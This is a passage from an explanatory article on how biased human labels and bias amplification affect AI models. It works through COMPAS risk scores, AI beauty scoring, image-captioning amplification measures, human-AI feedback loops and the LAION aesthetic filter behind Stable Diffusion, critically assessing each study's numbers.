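*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) works out how much difference this can make to programs that estimate whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The labels are arrest records rather than ratings, but they have a similar flaw. Courts want to know who commits another crime, while the records show only whom the police arrest. Surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, but Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that policing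 makes little difference to who gets arrested.

One of the programs was COMPAS, a commercial product. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones, meaning that among people who were not rearrested, it had rated a larger share of Black defendants as high risk. Its false negative rate, the share of rearrested people whom it had rated low risk, was higher for white defendants. Some people concluded that these gaps were a by-product of the higher rearrest rate among Black defendants.

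Fogliato and colleagues asked what would happen to the gaps if both groups really reoffended equally often. To keep the calculation simple, they assumed that there were no false arrests and that the police had caught every Black reoffender. For the rates to be equal, about 12 percent of the white defendants must then have reoffended without being caught. The researchers made no assumption about which ones.

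The effect shows up in an example with 1,000 white defendants, of whom the police rearrest 390. At the error rates in the COMPAS data (23 percent false positives and 48 percent false negatives), the program rates 203 of these 390 as high risk, along with 140 of the other 610. Now suppose 120 of the 610 reoffended without being caught.

| Hidden reoffenders rated high risk | True false positive rate | True false negative rate |
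|---|---|---|
| 0 of 120 | 29% | 60% |
| 28 of 120 | 23% | 55% |
| 62 of 120 | 16% | 48% |
| 120 of 120 | 4% | 37% |

A lower false positive rate for white defendants widens the first gap that ProPublica found, and a higher false negative rate for them widens the second. If the program rated between 28 and 62 of the 120 hidden reoffenders as high risk, neither gap would be narrower than it looked, and in most of these cases both would be wider. No split of the 120 between high and low risk would narrow both gaps.

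Defenders of COMPAS preferred a different measure, calibration. A score is calibrated if people with the same score are rearrested equally often, whatever their race. COMPAS passed this test, but Fogliato and colleagues found that it might fail if as few as 4 percent of white defendants had reoffended without being rearrested. At 7 percent, it might fail no matter which white defendants these were. In a second version of the test, 20 such hidden reoffenders were enough to make COMPAS fail, if all of them had a score of 8 out of 10.

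Biased labels can also make a fair score look unfair. In a test on 55,031 people, a risk score built from Pennsylvania sentencing records seemed to overestimate the risk for white offenders. But the difference could disappear if 6.9 percent of white reoffenders had escaped arrest.

These cases are extreme by design. The 20 people at score 8 were chosen because the result was most fragile there, and nobody knows how many hidden reoffenders there were. The analysis shows that a modest bias in the labels could overturn a finding about fairness, but it doesn't show that this happened.

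Calibration is even less informative about a beauty score. A model that copies the −0.4 offset is perfectly calibrated, because the people it scores at 3.0 have an average label of 3.0 in both groups.

### A beauty contest with software for judges

In 2016 Youth Laboratories, a company based in Russia and Hong Kong, held a contest called Beauty.AI in which software chose the winners from selfies. Of the 44 winners, nearly all were white, about six were Asian and one had dark skin. The Guardian quotes the law professor Bernard Harcourt calling the results "the perfect illustration of the problem" of algorithms that reproduce human prejudice.

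The contest is a poor illustration of label bias, however, because most of the software did not predict anyone's opinion of beauty. TNW's *The first AI-judged beauty contest taught us one thing* (2016) lists five programs, which measured wrinkles; pimples and pigmentation; symmetry; the difference between a person's real and apparent age; and similarity to models of the same race. CEW's *Are you ready to let a robot judge your looks?* adds that the organisers made their "ideal beauty" by averaging the faces of 905 models and actors. Prejudice could have entered through casting decisions or people's guesses about age, but the software did not simply copy the preferences of a crowd of raters.

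The organisers mostly blamed a lack of data. In Motherboard's *Why An AI-Judged Beauty Contest Picked Nearly All White Winners* (2016), the company's chief technology officer says that its collection of faces for estimating wrinkles had many more white people than Indians. In Cosmetics Business's *‘Racist’ result of robot-judged Beauty.AI contest causes uproar*, a project manager says that the contest received few entries from some ethnic groups. The company postponed its next contest.

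The second explanation, the makeup of the entrants, was given too little weight. Motherboard reports that 75 percent of the entrants were white Europeans, 7 percent came from India and 1 percent from Africa. If every entrant had had the same chance, about 33 of the 44 winners would have been white, and 37 or 38 were. Three or four would have come from India or Africa, with about a one in eight chance of one or none. (The percentages may be rough, since Motherboard gives the number of entrants as 600,000 and The Guardian as about 6,000.) The list of winners is therefore weak evidence of bias by itself. Motherboard also reports better evidence, the chief science officer's admission that the software sometimes discarded selfies of dark-skinned people if the light was too dim.

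### Two collections of rated faces

Researchers who train models on actual beauty ratings often use SCUT-FBP5500, a collection by Liang and colleagues in which 60 volunteers scored 5,500 faces, all either Asian (4,000) or Caucasian (1,500). The volunteers rated Asian women, Asian men, Caucasian women and Caucasian men as four separate sets, which makes the groups harder to compare. Someone who sees only Caucasian men may score them relative to one another. This could hide a prejudice against the whole group or create a gap between groups where there was none.

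Lebedeva, Guo and Ying's *MEBeauty* (2022) covers more groups, with about 2,500 faces of Asian, Black, Caucasian, Hispanic, Indian and Middle Eastern people. In the current release, 593 raters from different backgrounds gave 68,868 attractiveness ratings on a scale from 1 to 10, or about 28 per face. Because different people rated each face, the release adjusts for each rater's generosity before averaging the ratings, which changes some scores by as much as 1.2 points. This removes the personal offsets in the rating formula but not a group offset that the raters share. The ethnicity of most raters is missing, so users cannot easily check which groups of raters favoured which faces. The dataset's documentation warns that a model trained on it "learns only the preferences of these raters".

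### Testing beauty models on other faces

Hamel and Busch (2025), in *Analysis of Bias in Deep Learning Facial Beauty Regressors*, trained one model on each collection, with all scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1. They then ran both models on FairFace, the balanced collection that supplied the portraits for the income-guessing experiment. They had 84,729 pictures after dropping those in which their software found no face.

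A pair of ethnic groups satisfied parity if a statistical test found no significant difference between the two groups' scores. Of the 21 possible pairs among FairFace's seven ethnic groups, only one satisfied parity with the SCUT-trained model and two with the MEBeauty-trained model.

| Group in FairFace | SCUT-trained model | MEBeauty-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.460 | 0.525 |
| East Asian | 0.470 | 0.563 |
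| Hispanic | 0.479 | 0.548 |
| Indian | 0.493 | 0.550 |
| Middle Eastern | 0.500 | 0.555 |
| Southeast Asian | 0.455 | 0.547 |
| White | 0.479 | 0.556 |

These pass rates say more about the size of the sample than about the size of the bias. With about 12,000 faces per group, the test detects tiny differences. In the MEBeauty column, four pairs of groups have averages within 0.003 of each other, or about 0.03 points on the original ten-point scale. Only two pairs passed, so at least two of these four failed. The test statistic that Hamel and Busch report, H, also shows how much group membership matters overall. Dividing it by one less than the number of pictures gives the share of the variation in the pictures' ranks that goes with ethnic group:

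1,675.7 / 84,728 ≈ 0.020 for the SCUT-trained model

1,716.8 / 84,728 ≈ 0.020 for the MEBeauty-trained model

Ethnic group accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in both cases. The largest gap, between Middle Eastern and Southeast Asian faces in the SCUT column, is 0.045, or 0.18 points on the five-point scale.

Hamel and Busch argue that even slight differences can do disproportionate harm, which is a fair point about systems that pick only the highest scores. Their figures imply that the SCUT-trained model's scores have a standard deviation of roughly 0.11. If the scores follow a bell curve, a cut-off that admits 1 percent of the Middle Eastern faces would admit only about 0.3 percent of the Southeast Asian ones.

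The study's design cannot support its other conclusion, that the models amplify society's biases. Amplification means that the gap between groups is larger in a model's scores than in the labels, and FairFace has no beauty ratings to compare the scores with. Even an unbiased model might give the groups different average scores, because the photographs come from Flickr and may differ between groups in lighting, pose or expression.

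Hamel and Busch ran the SCUT-trained model on MEBeauty, which has ratings. They report the average prediction and average error for each group, and subtracting the error from the prediction gives the average label.

| Group in MEBeauty | Average label | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Black | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Caucasian | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Indian | 0.62 | 0.60 |
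| Middle Eastern | 0.59 | 0.66 |

The gap between the highest and lowest groups is 0.11 in the labels and 0.10 in the predictions. The gap between Caucasian and Asian faces grew from 0.04 to 0.09, while the gap between Caucasian and Black faces shrank slightly. In the opposite test, SCUT's raters scored Caucasian faces 0.03 higher than Asian ones, but the MEBeauty-trained model scored the two groups almost equally. There is no general amplification in these numbers, but they are not a proper test of it because each model learned from one set of raters and was compared with another. A proper test would compare predictions and labels for each group on held-back faces from the collection the model was trained on. Hamel and Busch held back a ninth of each collection but report only the overall error for those faces.

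### Biased labels or too few faces

It helps to separate label bias from unbalanced sampling because either can lead a model to give a group low scores. The models trained on MEBeauty and SCUT-FBP5500 both gave low scores to Black faces in FairFace, but probably for different reasons. MEBeauty's raters had given Black faces the lowest average label of any group, so its model may have learned that gap from them. SCUT-FBP5500 has no Black faces, so its raters could not have rated any low, and its model had to extrapolate from Asian and Caucasian faces.

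A model that has seen few faces from a group makes less reliable predictions about it, and adding faces with sound labels improves those predictions. But if the raters share a bias that makes them score the group 0.4 too low, adding more faces they have rated teaches the model that bias more precisely.

The cleanest way to isolate label bias is to have different groups rate the same faces. *Overcome Ethnic Discrimination with Unbiased Machine Learning for Facial Data Sets* (Danner, Hadžić et al., 2023) describes such a comparison, in which students at a German and a Chinese university rated faces from the SCUT collection. The German students gave European faces higher scores on average, and the Chinese students preferred Asian faces. The network trained on each group's ratings reproduced that group's preference. Because both networks were trained on the same faces, the difference between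 them must come from the ratings.

The Chinese students' preference is the reverse of the one in Liang and colleagues' labels, where Asian volunteers scored Caucasian faces slightly higher. This may be partly because Liang and colleagues had each group rated separately. The difference is also a reason not to assume that raters always favour people like themselves.

Ceccon and colleagues compared underrepresentation with biased labels by introducing each into the training data of seven datasets, including records of loans and arrests and two sets of medical images. In some runs they removed part or all of the disadvantaged group. In others they changed some or all of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They left the test data unchanged. Underrepresentation harmed fairness less than is commonly believed, and biased labels harmed it more, especially when the data also contained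 strong proxies for group membership.

The result is useful because most developers would have noticed only that people were missing from the data. But "unbiased" here means only that the researchers had not tampered with the test data, and the arrest records in it already had the flaw that Fogliato and colleagues describe. The datasets also do not include beauty ratings, and leaving a group out of the training data may do less harm to a model that predicts loan repayments than to one that interprets faces.

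### Changing one feature of a face

Researchers can sometimes find out what a model has learned by editing a face and seeing how its score changes. Fernandes, Soares and Arantes (2024), in *Analyzing VGG-19’s Bias in Facial Beauty Prediction*, trained a network on 6,848 rated pictures, about 80 percent of them from SCUT-FBP5500. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with ratings held back from training, but that figure doesn't show why some faces scored higher. The researchers then made more masculine and more feminine versions of 100 other faces. They expected the masculine versions of men to score higher, but the feminine versions scored higher for both sexes, by 0.01 to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

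The network probably learned this preference from its raters, since people in earlier experiments also preferred faces that researchers had made more feminine. Each comparison uses two versions of the same person's face, so differences between people cannot explain the result. The method can therefore detect a preference that does not show up in the test set, but it cannot be used to determine whether that preference is a prejudice.

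### Faces unlike the training pictures

A model reproduces its raters' average judgement only for faces similar to its training faces. In one experiment, researchers used face-recognition software to turn each face into 128 numbers, then trained a model to predict first impressions such as trustworthiness and competence. Most of the training faces were computer-generated ones that psychologists had altered to look, for example, more or less trustworthy. The correlation between predictions and labels was about 0.99 on altered faces left out of training, but these faces had near-copies in the training set. Their labels were also the amounts by which the psychologists had meant to change each impression, not people's ratings of the faces.

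When the researchers trained the model only on altered faces and tested it on 300 random faces that students had rated, the average correlation fell to 0.32. The model's competence scores for photographs of American politicians did not correlate significantly with people's ratings. People who judge politicians' competence from their faces pick the winner in about 70 percent of elections for governor and senator. The model picked 46 percent of winners for governor and 68 percent for senator, and neither result was clearly better than chance.

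A model that fails to copy a prejudice may still be unfair, because its errors may follow skin colour or age. The failure may also be specific to this model, because face-recognition software is built to identify the same person despite changes in expression, and expression strongly affects first impressions. Peterson and colleagues had real ratings for about a thousand realistic faces, and their formulas did predict how new participants would judge other faces. A company that bought a "competence" score could therefore get a good or a poor copy of strangers' prejudices, and it could not tell which from a high correlation on the vendor's own test pictures.

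## How a model's bias can exceed that of its raters

Bias amplification occurs when a model produces a larger gap between groups than the one in its labels. The excess comes from training, or from how a developer turns the model's scores into decisions, rather than from the raters.

### Why accuracy can widen a gap

Suppose raters called 60 percent of the faces in one group friendly and 40 percent of those in a second, equally large group. The photographs show which group a person belongs to, but nothing else that helps to predict the label. The most accurate yes-or-no classifier then labels everyone in the first group friendly and everyone in the second not friendly, because those are the more common labels in each group. This widens the gap from 20 percentage points to 100. The classifier matches the raters' labels 60 percent of the time. One that kept the gap at 20 points, by labelling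 a random 60 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second friendly, would match them only 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

If the model instead reported probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the gap would stay at 20 points. Converting those probabilities to yes or no widens it, much as majority votes and Bradley-Terry scores can widen gaps in labels. A beauty model that predicts average ratings avoids this problem, but the problem returns if someone uses the model to select everyone above a certain score.

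Photographs usually contain some evidence about the label. Suppose this evidence can be summarised as one number, which follows one bell curve for friendly faces and another for the rest, with centres D standard deviations apart. The best classifier combines this number with information about the group.

| D | Accuracy | Gap in labels | Gap in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no evidence) | 60% | 20 points | 100 points |
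| 0.5 | 63% | 20 points | 60 points |
| 1 | 71% | 20 points | 35 points |
| 2 | 85% | 20 points | 23 points |
| 3 | 93% | 20 points | 21 points |

The better the evidence, the less the classifier gains by relying on the group. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) derives a similar result for a single population, where the most accurate classifier gives the more common answer too often and correcting this makes it less accurate. Labels from one or a few raters are noisy, which limits how well any photograph can predict them, so a classifier trained on such labels gains more by relying on the group.

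### Two ways to measure it

Zhao, Wang and colleagues introduced the first widely used measure of this effect in *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017). They trained models to describe what people in photographs were doing and which objects were near them. For each activity or object, they calculated the shares of women and men, then checked whether the larger share was greater in the models' predictions than in the training data. Men made up 33 percent of the people cooking in the training pictures but only 16 percent in the predictions. For serving, the share of men fell from 40 to 12 percent.

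The larger share grew by an average of 5.0 percentage points for activities and 3.6 for objects. Fewer than half of the activities and about two-thirds of the objects showed any amplification. The effect was stronger where the training pictures were already unbalanced.

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found that this measure of bias amplification can record an increase in bias as a reduction when one group is larger than the other. Men made up 71 percent of everyone in the object pictures but only 56 percent of the people pictured with ovens, so ovens were associated with women. The measure classed ovens as associated with men because more than half of the people pictured with them were men. The model strengthened the association with women, and the measure recorded this as a reduction in bias.

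Their replacement compares how often each group gets a "yes" from the model and from the labels:

amplification = average over groups of s × (P(model says yes | group) − P(label is yes | group))

Here s is +1 for a group that gets "yes" labels more often than the average person, and −1 for a group that gets them less often. With several tasks, the result is also averaged over tasks. For two groups, it is half the growth in the gap, or 0.4 in the 60/40 example.

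One of Wang and Russakovsky's own examples shows the difference between the measures:

| Group | Labels: yes | Labels: no | Model: yes | Model: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 60 | 0 | 90 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 30 | 0 |

Group A received 30 of the 50 "yes" labels, or 60 percent, only because it is three times as large as group B. The older measure therefore treats A as the favoured group. A's share of the model's "yes" answers is zero, so the amplification by this measure is −0.6. The newer measure uses the rate of "yes" within each group. A's rate falls from 33 percent to zero, and B's rises from 67 to 100 percent. Both changes widen the existing gap, so the amplification is +0.33.

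The newer measure also separates errors in detecting objects from errors in predicting gender. By Zhao and colleagues' measure, the model had exaggerated the link between men and keyboards, with the share of men among people shown with keyboards rising from 70 to 83 percent. Wang and Russakovsky found that the model detected keyboards less often in pictures of men than it should have, but mistook women beside keyboards for men. It also predicted "man" too often across all the pictures, 75.6 percent of the time instead of 71.2. Adjusting the cut-off to correct this reduced the original measure of amplification for objects from 0.040 to 0.001. Much of the 2017 result for objects may therefore reflect a badly chosen cut-off rather than a tendency to exaggerate each stereotype.

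A model that copies a shared prejudice perfectly has an amplification of zero, so neither measure tests fairness. When there are no labels, the result depends on what the researcher compares the model with. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model fill in pronouns in sentences about occupations. Amplification was 0.137 when they compared its choices with an equal split between "he" and "she", but −0.125 when they used US employment figures instead.

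### When models amplify and when they do not

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) investigated what causes amplification, using image datasets whose bias they could control. They took small images of clothes, animals and other things, and randomly assigned half of the categories to a positive class and half to a negative one. They then inverted some of the images to create two artificial groups, inverted and ordinary. In one version, they inverted 20 percent of the positive images and 80 percent of the negative ones.

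The models consistently amplified the bias when inversion partly predicted the class, and usually more so as the bias grew. They could not amplify it when inversion had no connection with the class, because there was no bias, or when inversion determined the class completely, because the bias was already as large as possible.

Amplification was strongest early in training. Inversion is easy to see, so the models quickly learned to recognise it and used it to guess the class before they had learned much about the objects. When the researchers swapped the two tasks, so that the models had to predict inversion and the objects defined the groups, the models' early bias was smaller than the bias in the data. In another experiment, they blended two pictures, one showing the group and the other the class. Models reduced the bias when the group picture was faint and amplified it when that picture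 was dominant.

Amplification also depended on the size of the model and the amount of training data. Very small and very large models amplified bias more than those in between, and the small ones did so because they relied on easy features. Models trained on very little data amplified less, probably because they had not learned the bias properly. The most accurate setting did not give the least amplification, so a developer who tunes only for accuracy may miss a fairer model.

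Later work is consistent with much of this account. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) predicts that an intermediate penalty on complexity can reduce a bias, and its experiments support the prediction. In *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025), amplification under ordinary training rose from 0.265 to 1.077 as the skew in the training data rose from 0.90 to 0.99. These values use a different scale from Wang and Russakovsky's. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of automated scoring of students who are still learning English, shows that amplification arises when a model wrongly gives high scores to more of the other students and low scores to more of the learners. The paper predicts this pattern when learners are scarce in the training data.

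Photographs of faces seem to meet the conditions for amplification, because sex and skin colour are easy to see while the features that make a face look friendly or attractive are harder to learn. But Hall and colleagues tested only yes-or-no answers and artificial groups. Their results provide little evidence about models that predict an average rating, to which the mechanism in the 60/40 example does not apply.

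### How a biased model changes people's judgements

A model can also make people more biased. In the main experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people each looked at 100 arrays of 12 faces. Each array appeared for half a second, and participants said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the arrays were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53 percent of the time.

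The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers. On 300 new arrays, it chose "more sad" about 65 percent of the time. To find out why, they trained it again on other sets of labels. In the table, "lean" is the percentage of "more sad" answers minus 50.

| Training labels | Labels that were correct | Lean in labels | Lean in model |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 100% | 0 | 1 |
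| True answers, some switched to "more sad" | 97% | 3 | 3 |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 | 15 |
| Random answers with a slight lean | 50% | 3 | 50 |

The last row is like the 60/40 example, but with 53 and 47 percent. The faces give no clue to a random label, so "more sad" is always the best guess, and the network gave that answer every time. This bias is a preference for one answer rather than a gap between groups, but the arithmetic is the same.

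Another 50 people then did the task, first alone and then with the network trained on participants' answers. Alone, they chose "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time. In the next stage, they answered, saw the network's answer to the same array, and could change their own. They changed it in 33 percent of the cases where the network disagreed. Their initial answers on each trial, given before they saw the network's, also shifted toward "more sad", from 50.7 percent in the first block of trials to 61.4 percent in the last.

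For comparison, the researchers replaced the network with people. A second group studied the original participants' answers and then judged new arrays. They chose "more sad" 54.8 percent of the time, not significantly more often than the original participants had. A third group saw the second group's answers and did not become measurably more biased, changing their own answer in only 11 percent of disagreements.

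The network's answers were also more biased than the second group's, so this comparison alone does not show that people trust machines more. Glickman and Sharot ran two more versions in which they misled participants about the source of the answers. When people believed the network's answers came from a person, their own "more sad" answers rose from 50.5 to 55.3 percent. When they believed human answers came from an AI, the figure rose from 49.0 to 54.6 percent. Both the answers and the belief that they came from an AI therefore contributed to the increase in bias.

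The effect extended to a social stereotype. Another 100 people repeatedly chose which of six faces most likely belonged to a financial manager. The faces were those of White, Asian and Black people, one man and one woman from each group. Between two rounds, participants saw pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85 percent of which showed White men. They chose White men 32.4 percent of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2 percent afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the rate changed from 28.4 to 27.3 percent. The researchers did not establish how long the effect lasts.

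Recommendations can similarly influence how people judge faces. For *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (2025), Allan, Azcona and colleagues asked people to choose character traits that fitted strangers' faces, first alone and then with recommendations that supposedly came from an AI. Recommendations that followed gender stereotypes made the choices more stereotyped, and recommendations that contradicted them reversed the original bias. In the second of two experiments with single-word recommendations, people took up 46 percent of the bias in the stereotyped recommendations but only 29 percent of the opposite bias. The recommendations were on the screen while people chose, so the experiment shows that people follow them but not whether the bias lasts afterwards.

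Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested whether an AI's bias persists in people after the AI is removed. Students sorted pictures of fictional tissue samples by their main colour, with help from a simulated AI that was always wrong about one kind of sample. Students who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy misclassified 29 percent of those samples with its help and 19 percent after it was removed. After the removal, they misclassified 3 percent of samples that were equally close to an even mix but had the other main colour. This suggests that some of the bias stayed with them, at least for the rest of the session.

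### When scores produce the next labels

A model's scores can also affect future labels by determining whom people see. Suppose users of a dating app like one in ten of the profiles they see, regardless of group, but an old model gives the first of two equally large groups 60 percent of the views. Out of 1,000 views, the first group gets 60 likes and the second gets 40. If the developer uses the number of likes as labels for the next model, the labels will favor the first group even though users have no preference between the two.

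The later split depends on how the app uses the new scores. If it gives out views in proportion to likes, the split stays at 60 to 40. If it favours popular profiles more strongly, for example by giving each group views in proportion to the square of its likes, the first group's share of views rises to 69, 84 and then 96 percent over three rounds. If the developer instead divides likes by views, both groups have the same rate of one like per ten views and the gap disappears. But that correction works only if both groups still get some views.

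*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists this kind of feedback among nine sources of bias. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that bias compounds from one generation of models to the next. It cites hiring experiments in which people paired with a moderately biased system copied its racial preferences almost exactly, and argues that those decisions then affect the data developers use to train the next model.

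Experiments have measured how slightly biased answers produce a more biased model, and how a biased model makes people more biased. But Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the answers of people influenced by the first. The claim that bias keeps growing over many rounds is therefore an inference, and it would be false if, for example, developers collected new labels from people who had not seen the earlier model's scores.

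### When a model is less biased than a rater

A model trained on many people's ratings can be less biased than an individual rater, because it learns the raters' average prejudice. Suppose that raters' offsets for a group vary around the shared offset g with standard deviation d. The average squared offset is then g² + d² for a randomly chosen rater and g² for the model. If g is −0.4 points and d is 0.3, the square roots of these values, which give the typical size of the offset, are 0.5 for a rater and 0.4 for the model. If the raters' prejudices cancel out, g is zero and the model has no offset, but the typical rater is still off by 0.3 points. However, a rater whose offset is −0.1 is less biased than a model that has learned an offset of −0.4.

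Models that generate answers can improve on their teachers in a similar way. *Transcendence* (2024) considers an expert who knows the right answer but sometimes answers at random. If the expert does this on 30 percent of yes-or-no questions, they are right 85 percent of the time, since half of the random answers are correct. A model that has learned these probabilities and always gives the most likely answer is right every time. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) explains that this also works with several experts, provided their errors are uncorrelated. Choosing the most likely answer removes scattered errors but strengthens a tendency that most raters share, which is how a gap of 20 points became one of 100.

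A model may also lack information that influenced its raters. If raters saw a commenter's profile picture but the model receives only the text, the model can apply the raters' prejudice only to the extent that the wording reveals the commenter's group.

When the correct answers are known, a developer can avoid the raters' bias by training on those answers instead of the raters' judgements. The network that Glickman and Sharot trained on the faces' true average emotion was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the participants, and had almost no preference for "more sad". In another of their experiments, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were moving to the right. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points after they worked with an algorithm that was always correct.

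## Ratings that shape image generators and chatbots

Developers also use predicted ratings to train other models. They can use the predictions to filter the pictures an image generator learns from, or as a reward, a number that a chatbot is trained to increase. The raters' taste then affects everyone who uses the finished system, including people who never asked for a rating.

### Whose taste trained the filter

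Image generators such as Stable Diffusion learn from captioned pictures on the web, many of which are blurry or dull. LAION, a nonprofit founded by Christoph Schuhmann, published LAION-5B, a collection of links to 5.86 billion pictures. To find the attractive ones, Schuhmann trained the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which estimates how people would answer "How much do you like this image" on a scale from 1 to 10. Its input is a list of numbers computed from the picture by CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. According to LAION, the first version learned from only 5,000 rated images.

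In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) trace the ratings behind the later, widely used version to three collections.

| Collection | Images | Average ratings per image | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 photographs | 210 | Members of an English-language photography contest site |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 generated pictures | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
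| LAION-Logos | 26,730 pictures from LAION-5B | 1.48 | 18 volunteers |

The predictor learned from one average score per image, so a picture with one rating counted as much as a photograph with 200. At most 312 people rated the two smaller collections, which supply 40 percent of the images. The 50 most active raters gave 87.4 percent of the ratings for the generated pictures, and therefore determined roughly 30 percent of the predictor's labels.

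The collections also measure different things. Members of the contest site judged how good a photograph was for a set theme, such as skylines. Photographs on unpleasant themes, such as fear, tended to score lower. The other two groups rated each picture by itself. Schuhmann combined all three, using each collection once, because that suited his "subjective taste".

Thoukydidis and hlky called these datasets limited in *COLLABORATION BETWEEN LAION AND THE STABLE HORDE* and announced that a volunteer community would rate more pictures. Taylor and colleagues report that LAION had not released a new aesthetic model as of January 2026.

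### What the filter kept

LAION used the predictor to select about 1.2 billion pictures with English captions and scores of at least 4.5. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on this selection. About 625,000 of the pictures, or one in 1,900, scored at least 6.5, and researchers often use this smaller set to train image generators further.

To find out what the stricter cut-off favours, Taylor and colleagues searched the captions for words that describe groups of people. For each word they calculated the pointwise mutual information:

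PMI = log (P(score ≥ 6.5 | caption contains the word) / P(score ≥ 6.5))

The result is positive if pictures with the word pass the cut-off more often than the average picture, and negative if they pass less often. Captions that mentioned women had the highest value of any group. Pictures whose captions mentioned men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims were more likely to drop out, while those whose captions mentioned Hindus, Buddhists or Christians passed more often than average.

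The captions left in the 6.5 set rarely mention some groups. "Woman" or "women" appears in 15,706 captions, "gay" or "gays" in 102, "lesbian" or "lesbians" in 20, and "nonbinary" in none. These counts also depend on how often people use such words in captions in the first place.

The audit shows which captions passed, but not whether the predictor would score a woman higher than a man in the same scene. For example, captions that mention women may more often belong to posed portraits. Some search terms were also ambiguous. A search for "white" finds white walls and wedding dresses too. "White" appeared in 9,617 captions and "Latino" (with its variants) in only 26, though both had a PMI of −0.95. Every picture in the comparison had already scored at least 4.5, so the audit cannot show whom the first cut-off removed.

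Taylor and colleagues also ran the predictor on about 330,000 artworks, whose cultures and styles are better documented. Most came from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. The table shows six of the museum's 19 departments.

| Department | Images | Median score | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 1 |
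| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0 |

Only 177 of the museum's 249,351 images reached 6.5, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. Taylor and colleagues say the predictor has an "imperial gaze" that judges art by white Western tastes. The table only partly supports this. Greek and Roman art, which is central to the Western tradition, has the lowest median, and European sculpture scored about as low as African art. Much of the difference seems to be between flat pictures and photographs of objects, as Taylor and colleagues partly acknowledge. But a filter that favours flat pictures still disadvantages cultures whose artists mostly made masks, pots or textiles.

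The second art collection, WikiArt, consists mainly of paintings, so this problem is smaller. Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes made up 39 percent of its 81,444 images but 73 percent of those that scored at least 6.5. Of the 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, 208 scored that high, compared with one of the 762 by Picasso and none of the 479 by Dalí.

The predictor's preference for realism is unsurprising, given that it was trained mostly on photographers' votes on photographs. But Taylor and colleagues didn't retrain it without those photographs, so they cannot rule out that CLIP, which supplies its input, is partly responsible.

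### Beauty and good qualities in generated faces

If an image generator has learned the halo effect, the faces it generates for "intelligent" should resemble those it generates for "attractive". Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, tested this with 26,400 faces, half from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and half from the newer 3.5 Medium. Each prompt asked for a front photo of, for example, a trustworthy Black woman. The prompts varied by race (Asian, Black or White), sex and trait, using five pairs of opposites that covered attractiveness and the four traits from the beauty-filter experiment described earlier. Some prompts named no trait. Each model generated 200 faces per combination.

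The researchers used CLIP and a face-recognition network to turn every face into a list of numbers, then measured the distances between the lists. For each trait and group they calculated:

L = (average distance to "unattractive" faces) − (average distance to "attractive" faces)

L is positive if the faces are closer to the attractive ones. In both generators, it was positive for the good qualities and negative for their opposites. All the results were statistically significant except the one for sociable Asian men.

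The significance tests make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the 40,000 distances come from comparing only 200 faces with 200 others and are not independent. The effects were also small on a second measure, the difference between two average correlations. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, this difference ranged from 0.013 for White women to 0.084 for Asian women when the researchers used CLIP. The effects' consistent direction across traits and groups is more convincing than any single test.

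"Intelligent" and "attractive" faces may resemble each other mainly because both are young and well groomed. Faces generated for positive traits tended to look younger, and in the newer generator "unhappy" women looked older and wore no make-up. Associating intelligence with youth and grooming would still be a stereotype, but a broader one than the halo effect.

Doh and colleagues then gave the faces to three programs that classify people as men or women. One of them, DeepFace, classified 68.7 percent of the "happy" women from Stable Diffusion 2.1 as women, but only 11.3 percent of the "unhappy" ones. For men, its classification matched the prompt at least 98.5 percent of the time. The generator may have drawn some unhappy women with masculine faces, which would explain part of the gap. But a second program, FairFace, classified at least 88.7 percent of the women correctly for every trait,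 so most of the faces must have contained enough evidence to identify them as women.

The associations may have come from aesthetic filtering, captions or another source, and the experiment doesn't show which. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* reports that versions of Stable Diffusion that use CLIP to interpret prompts learn people's biased impressions of faces. CLIP's training used pictures and captions and did not require anyone to rate a face.

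### From a rater's choice to a chatbot's training

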